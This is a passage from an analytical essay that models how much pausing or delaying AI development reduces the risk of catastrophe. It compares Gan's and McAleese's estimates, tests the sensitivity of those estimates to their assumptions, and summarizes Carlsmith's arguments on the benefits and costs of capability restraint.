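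The scenario allows 30 months, 18 of development plus the 12-month delay, so the 17.2-month minimum fits easily. But that minimum depends on a σ that nobody has measured. If research were only a times as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would be 17.2/a months, which exceeds 30 when a is below 0.57. No policy could then satisfy both the cap and the 12-month limit.

A productivity of 0.57 would not be enough either, because a company that spends all its compute on safety never develops the model. Gan looks for a plan that allows for both safety work and development. The company first spends all its compute on safety for 12 months, which adds 12 × 0.236, or 2.83, to S. It then repeats the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute and spends the rest on safety, which adds 18 × 0.223, or about 4.01, for a total of 6.84.

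The company is still advancing at full pace at the end, so it needs 4.74 rather than 4.05. Dividing 4.74 by 6.84 gives 0.69, so the plan works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. If it is between 57 and 69 percent as productive, Gan can neither find a plan that works nor show that none exists.

Customers bear most of the cost. They get no service until development ends at month 30, and they lose 13 percent of its value over five years. At the 0.69 limit the risk is 8 percent. If a regulator could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, the cheapest plan of this type would need only 7.5 months of learning, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. Its risk would be 8 percent, exactly the cap, compared with 2 percent for the stricter plan under the same assumption.

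If the company went back to its usual 5 percent safety share after the year of learning, the second stage would add only 1.55, for a total of 4.38. Research would then have to be 1.08 times as productive as Gan assumes for the plan to work. Whether the plan is feasible at the baseline productivity therefore depends on how the company uses its spare compute after the pause.

The cap alone does little to limit the total danger. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to 1.48, which implies a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan's plans do much better only because their hazard stays far below the cap until near the end.

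### Why the two estimates are so far apart

McAleese estimates that a year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, while Gan estimates 35 points. Their different starting risks, 50 percent for McAleese and 75 percent for Gan, explain little of this gap, because Gan's pause would still lower a 50 percent risk by about 28 points.

Most of the gap comes from the rate of learning. In McAleese's model, the first year of research cuts the hazard by 2.9 percent, while at Gan's value of σ a year of research removes 64 percent of later hazard. Gan assumes that a year of research adds about 36 times as much to S as it does in McAleese's model.

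McAleese's rate is an average over about half a century, starting when the field was small and most of its work concerned systems that did not yet exist. Gan's applies to a single year when AI can already do all the coding at a leading company. McAleese also guessed the yearly progress directly, while Gan inferred it from a forecast about regulation and attributed the whole effect to time.

Neither rate works in the other's setting. If research had removed 64 percent of the hazard every year since 2022, a 50 percent risk would have fallen to about 1 percent by 2026, when the AI Futures Project used 75 percent in its example. If research in Gan's scenario were only as productive as McAleese supposed, a 12-month pause would lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points, because the year of learning would remove 0.040 from the cumulative hazard but running the existing model for that year would add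 0.028.

Both figures could be right if safety research becomes about 36 times as productive by the time AI automates coding. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that current models already make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. That supports some increase, but nobody has measured how large it is. Applying Gan's rate to a delay that happens before AI can automate coding would therefore probably overstate the benefit. Using McAleese's rate for a pause during the takeoff assumes that capable AI adds nothing to safety research.

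## Testing which assumptions drive the result

McAleese's estimate of one point a year and Gan's of 35 differ mainly because they assume different rates at which research reduces hazard. To find out which other assumptions matter, a modeler can give every version of the model the same starting risk and progress so far. Any remaining difference in the value of a delay then comes from the assumptions.

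### One more year under nine assumptions

The illustration below assumes that the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if dangerous AI arrives now and 40 percent if it arrives in five years. For each version of the model, the modeler adjusts the rate of progress until the model reproduces both figures, then moves the arrival date from year 5 to year 6. The figures are invented, and only the differences between rows matter.

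The simplest case holds staff and productivity constant. If safety knowledge S scales the probability directly, as in Bostrom's model, S must reach ln 2 (0.69) by year 5 to halve the risk from 80 to 40 percent, so it grows by 0.139 a year. The sixth year multiplies the remaining risk by 0.87, lowering it by 5.2 points to 34.8 percent. If S scales the hazard instead, as in Gan's model, the same halving takes a 68 percent cut in hazard, so S must reach 1.15 by year 5. The sixth year then lowers the risk by 6.6 points.

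| Assumption about progress | Fall in year 6 if S scales probability (points) | Fall in year 6 if S scales hazard (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant staff and productivity | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Straight line in percentage points | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| S proportional to ln(1 + t) | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Researchers grow 25% a year, λ = 1 | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| Researchers grow 25% a year, λ = 0.5 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Compute doubles every year, exponent 0.5 | 11.8 | 15.1 |
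| Productivity is five times higher in the last year, and the extra year comes after capable models exist | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| The same, but the extra year comes before they exist | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| The remaining work needs a serial stage that ends in year 7 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, five years of parallel work halves the risk, and any further reduction depends on a stage that nobody can finish before year 7.

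λ matters only if the field is growing, because with a constant headcount the fitting step absorbs it into σ. If the field grows 25 percent a year, raising λ from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the fall from 6.0 to 8.0 points. The fall depends on how fast effective research grows, so doubling the staff every year at λ = 0.5 gives the same 11.8-point fall as the compute row.

The timing of the extra year matters more. The two rows with late productivity have the same history and arrival date, but the fall is more than four times as large if the extra year comes after capable models exist. So a rule that holds companies at the last safe stage adds a more productive year than a rule that slows all AI research today.

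Whether returns saturate matters almost as much. The straight line and the logarithm fit the same two figures, but their estimates of what the sixth year adds to S differ by a factor of 3.5. In the logarithmic version, the first year adds 0.27 and the sixth adds only 0.06.

The versions also give different risks for the years in between. When S scales the probability, the risk for an arrival in year 3 is 47 percent in the logarithmic version, 53 percent with constant progress, 56 percent on the straight line, and 63 percent if productivity jumps only in the last year. So a forecaster who states a risk for one intermediate date, as well as for the two ends, rules out some of these shapes, but few published forecasts give all three.

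Scaling the hazard instead of the probability makes most of the falls about a quarter to a third larger but hardly changes their order. The straight line stays at 8.0 because it is defined in terms of probability in both columns.

### The refitting trap

In every row of the table, the two risks stay the same and the rate of progress changes to fit them. Changing an assumption without refitting the rate gives a different answer. In the version with constant progress, S grows by 0.139 a year. If compute instead doubles every year and the modeler doesn't refit the model, research accelerates, and the risk at year 5 is 12 percent rather than 40. A year's delay then removes 7.6 points, compared with 11.8 after refitting. Both calculations are correct, but the first shows the effect of faster compute growth, and the second shows how much a delay helps when the two risks are held fixed.

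The two answers can be far apart in Gan's pause equation. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, σ is 0.043 a month, and the hazard during a 12-month pause adds up to 0.022. The year of research multiplies the later hazard by 0.596, which reduces it to 0.827 if the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent. The total hazard of 0.849 gives a 57 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 40 percent under Gan's original assumption. The pause then lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, about half the original reduction.

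But the 75 percent already includes the benefit of ordinary safety research. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed adds 1.55 to S over the 18 months. If that research works half as well and the AI systems are just as dangerous as before, Gan calculates a full-speed risk of 93.5 percent. The pause then lowers the risk to about 81 percent, a reduction of only 13 percentage points.

In this second case, the pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 1.08, twice as much as in the first. It lowers the risk by fewer percentage points because the starting risk is so high.

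The choice of what to hold fixed can even reverse the sign of a result, as it does for Gan's cap on monthly hazard. With research half as productive and the full-speed risk held at 75 percent, the cap raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points, because the company spends so long at dangerous levels while it waits for safety knowledge. With the hazards held fixed instead, the same cap lowers the risk from 93.5 to 88.1 percent.

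Whether to rescale the hazards depends on what the modeler has learned. Someone who trusts an overall forecast of 75 percent, but doesn't know how productive the research behind it is, should keep the forecast and rescale the hazards. Someone who learns that a safety method works less well than expected should keep the hazards and let the forecast rise. Holding the forecast fixed in that case assumes that whenever safety research turns out to be less effective, the danger also turns out to be smaller by an offsetting amount.

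Refitting also hides a circular result. Gan fitted σ to the effect of a 12-month pause, so the 35-point value of that pause is an input. Changing the rest of the model can't move it as long as the modeler refits σ to the same target. To test the result, the modeler has to vary the target or calculate the value of a different delay. Gan varies the target in the paper on compute allocation. If the pause leaves 30 percent, σ rises to 0.117 a month, and if it leaves 50 percent, σ falls to 0.060.

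Gan also varies the starting risk while keeping the proportional cut in hazard the same. The pause then lowers a 90 percent risk to 57 percent, a 25 percent risk to 10 percent, and a 10 percent risk to about 4 percent. So a year's pause that lowers risk by 35 percentage points on the AI Futures Project's estimate would lower it by about 6 points on that of a typical respondent in the surveys of AI researchers.

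### What Gan's robustness tests measure

Most of the tests in the compute paper concern whether chips for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares how much hazard each option removes for a given loss of customer services. Taking chips from capability research delays the finished model, and customers lose more from that delay if they could use the chips that finishing would free. Gan calculates that taking chips from customers removes more hazard for the same loss if customers would receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute after development ends. Below that level, taking them from capability research removes more.

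Changing an assumption can leave this threshold nearly the same but greatly change the value of a delay, as happens with the split between state hazard and step hazard. Gan's baseline divides the total hazard equally between the two. The threshold is 65.3 percent if a quarter of the total is state hazard, and 61.8 percent if three quarters is.

Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent. For a 12-month pause when capability is halfway through its range, with the usual safety share and the original schedule afterward, Gan's pause formula gives a remaining risk of about 60 percent if a quarter of the hazard is state hazard, 67 percent if half is, and 73 percent if three quarters is. The pause therefore lowers the risk by about 15 percentage points in the first case but only 2 in the last. The split hardly changes the effect of a pause at the start, when the model is too weak to do much harm.

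In extreme cases, the split between step hazard and state hazard can determine whether delay helps at all. In the paper on racing labs, Gan describes a world with no step hazard and the same state hazard at every level of capability. Safety knowledge there depends only on the date, so a slower company faces the same monthly hazards as a faster one, plus extra months of hazard at the end. Delay therefore always adds risk, even though research is productive. If there is only step hazard, slower development never raises the risk, and it lowers the risk if researchers keep learning.

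The second test varies ψ, the part of normal learning that needs no dedicated compute. Gan's threshold rises with ψ, from 63.5 percent at one half to 75.2 percent at three quarters and 116 percent at nine tenths. How ψ affects the value of a delay depends on what the company does with its chips during the pause. The next table shows the risk that remains after a 12-month pause at the start, followed, as before, by the original schedule.

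| Learning that needs no dedicated compute (ψ) | Research and safety compute goes to customers | Safety share stays at 5% | Research compute goes to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 48% | 40% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 40% | 33% |

If the safety share doesn't change, ψ has no effect. A higher ψ makes a pause that serves customers look better and one that funds safety research look worse. At ψ = 0.9, the choice between them changes the remaining risk by 10 points, compared with 42 at ψ = 0.5.

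In the compute paper, Gan tests the loss of old knowledge in another way. A regulator has to fix each use's share of compute without knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, including one where knowledge loses value as models get stronger, and calculates the regret, which is how much higher the risk is than if the regulator had known the truth. The regret is at most 0.28 points in ten of them. It is much larger in the other three, where safety work also speeds up capability, so that assumption can also change the answer.

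Low regret means that the regulator would have made nearly the same choice anyway. The risk still varies widely, and under one fixed rule it is 99 percent if danger continues after development ends. These tests hold the hazards fixed, so the starting risk changes too.

The paper on risk ceilings comes closer to measuring the value of delay. For ten versions of safety research, it calculates how much several rules lower the risk when each rule can delay any capability level by at most a year. Here Gan holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent and adjusts every rule to use the whole year. The next table shows the fall in risk, in percentage points, for five of the versions. A negative number means the rule raises the risk.

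| Version of safety research | Pause, with research compute moved to safety | Minimum shares for safety and customers | Cap on monthly hazard | Only older models may do AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.8 | 58.6 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Half as productive | 35.0 | 34.7 | −20.8 | −6.4 |
| Productivity triples as capability rises | 55.3 | 63.2 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
| Half of knowledge carries over to stronger models | 41.9 | 47.2 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
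| State hazard continues after development | 55.5 | 64.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

The first two rules move compute into safety research early, and they lower the risk by at least 34 points in all five versions. The cap and the restriction to older models mostly slow a company near the end, when its models are already dangerous, so their value depends on whether late research is unusually productive. The cap's effect ranges from a 21-point increase in risk to a 65-point reduction, with the same year of delay in each case.

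The last row also shows that an assumption can matter much more for one measure than for another. In the baseline, danger ends when AI surpasses top human experts, for example because a controlled AI at that level helps align its successors. If danger continues, Gan's funding threshold barely changes, reaching only 65.8 percent even when 82 percent of all hazard comes after AI passes that level. But the value of the cap rises from 10.5 to 52.3 points, because knowledge gained at the end of development then protects people for years afterward.

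### Changing several assumptions together

Varying one assumption at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. In the illustration at the start of this section, the timing of the extra year makes no difference if productivity is constant, so a modeler who tested timing only in that version would drop it from the analysis. With late productivity five times higher, the same test changes the fall from 3.0 to 12.8 points. The effect of higher late productivity also depends on when the extra year comes, since it raises the value of a late year and lowers the value of an early one.

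Gan finds a similar interaction between assumptions when calculating the best time to start a 12-month pause. If all knowledge transfers, the company should pause at once, whether productivity stays constant or triples as capability rises. If productivity is constant but half of the knowledge is lost, the best start is month 2.1, though waiting until then gains only 0.03 points over pausing at once. If productivity triples and half of the knowledge is lost, the best start moves to month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

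The two changes reinforce each other because both favor later research. The effect is stronger still if development at full speed would take 36 months instead of 18. In that case, the best start is month 26, and waiting until then gains 6.2 points.

The simplest way to find out whether the effect of one assumption depends on another is to run every combination. Four assumptions with two values each need only 16 runs. Six assumptions with three values each need 729, which is still a small job for a model of this kind. However, a full grid gives the most extreme combinations the same weight as the others, even if nobody believes them.

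Random draws avoid this. The modeler gives each input a range and a probability for each part of the range, then draws a full set of inputs many thousands of times. Jones used this method for his spending model. For a delay, each draw should go through the same steps:

1. Draw all the inputs, including the position of the extra time and whether the research has a serial stage.
2. Either refit the hazards to the chosen starting risk or leave them fixed, and make the same choice in every draw.
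3. Calculate the risk at the original date and at the later date from that one set of inputs, and record the difference.

Some of the inputs should be correlated. Someone who thinks today's models are a poor guide to later ones should expect old knowledge to lose value, and might also expect research on later models to be more productive. Drawing these two inputs independently would too rarely produce the combination that moved Gan's best start. They also must not both include the same loss.

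A model's average result over uncertain inputs can differ from its result at the average inputs. With the full-speed risk held at 75 percent, Gan's pause equation gives a 40 percent risk after a pause at Gan's value for research productivity. If research is instead equally likely to achieve nothing or to be twice as productive as Gan assumes, the average productivity is the same, but the risk after a pause is 76 percent in the first case and 17 percent in the second, an average of 46 percent. Uncertainty about productivity therefore reduces the pause's benefit from 35 percentage points to about 29.

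After the draws, the modeler can fix one input at its central value, repeat the draws and see how much the spread of results narrows. The input that narrows the spread most when fixed is the most worth measuring. The share of draws in which delay raises the risk is also worth reporting, because delay can bring an average gain of 10 points and still have a one-in-four chance of making things worse.

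### Costs and uncertainties outside the formula

P(T) − P(T + D) counts only the chance of catastrophe from AI and assumes that the delay happens as planned. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, examines both limits in the tenth essay of his series on the alignment problem. The essay is about "capability restraint", or deliberately limiting AI development. He considers the basic case for restraint obvious, since safety work takes time even when AI systems do most of it. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably use a lot of restraint as AI approached transformative power, even though this would postpone the benefits of safe superintelligence. But he has doubts about the forms of restraint available in practice, especially between countries.

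The result depends a lot on who slows down. A company that is ahead can use its lead for safety work, but only until the lead runs out. A company that drops out of the race can still publish safety research, but the remaining companies will keep creating the danger.

In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Compared with the first country winning the race, the risk is 40 points lower if both hold back, but 10 points higher if only the first country does, because its rival then builds superintelligence first.

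A modeler can assign a probability q to the rival rushing anyway. The value of going slowly is then 40 · (1 − q) − 10 · q points, which is positive as long as q is below 80 percent. This counts only the risk of extinction, so a country that also cares who controls the resulting world order would need more confidence that its rival won't rush.

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by rushing whatever the other does. Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country that rushes while the other holds back gets a better position if things go well but adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and it could reasonably refuse that trade. But a country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. He adds that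 the comparison fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, since that side would rush regardless and wouldn't want an agreement.

Restraint can also do harm that the formula leaves out. Carlsmith's main concerns are that international restraint may concentrate power, centralize AI development, and unwisely let authoritarian governments gain ground. A badly designed policy could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Unused progress could also build up during a slowdown and then reach a society that has not had time to adapt.

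Some of these drawbacks fit into the model. A modeler can represent a sudden release of stored-up progress by making step hazard rise more than proportionally with speed. Concentration of power needs a separate outcome with its own probability, because it could happen even if the AI systems stay under control. Adding it to P would hide the trade-off that Carlsmith wants people to weigh.

The design of the restraint also affects the research inputs. Carlsmith criticizes proposals that shut down nearly all AI development, because the extra time is meant for alignment research. If a shutdown stopped all safety learning, a 12-month pause followed by the original schedule would result in a 76 percent risk in Gan's equation, one percentage point higher than with no pause.

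Carlsmith concludes that people should work to be able to restrain AI development if safety requires it, and that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference. He accepts that further evidence could show the available forms of restraint to be worse on balance than going without them, even while a significant risk of misaligned AI remains. He disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to abandon technical work and put almost all its effort into restraint.
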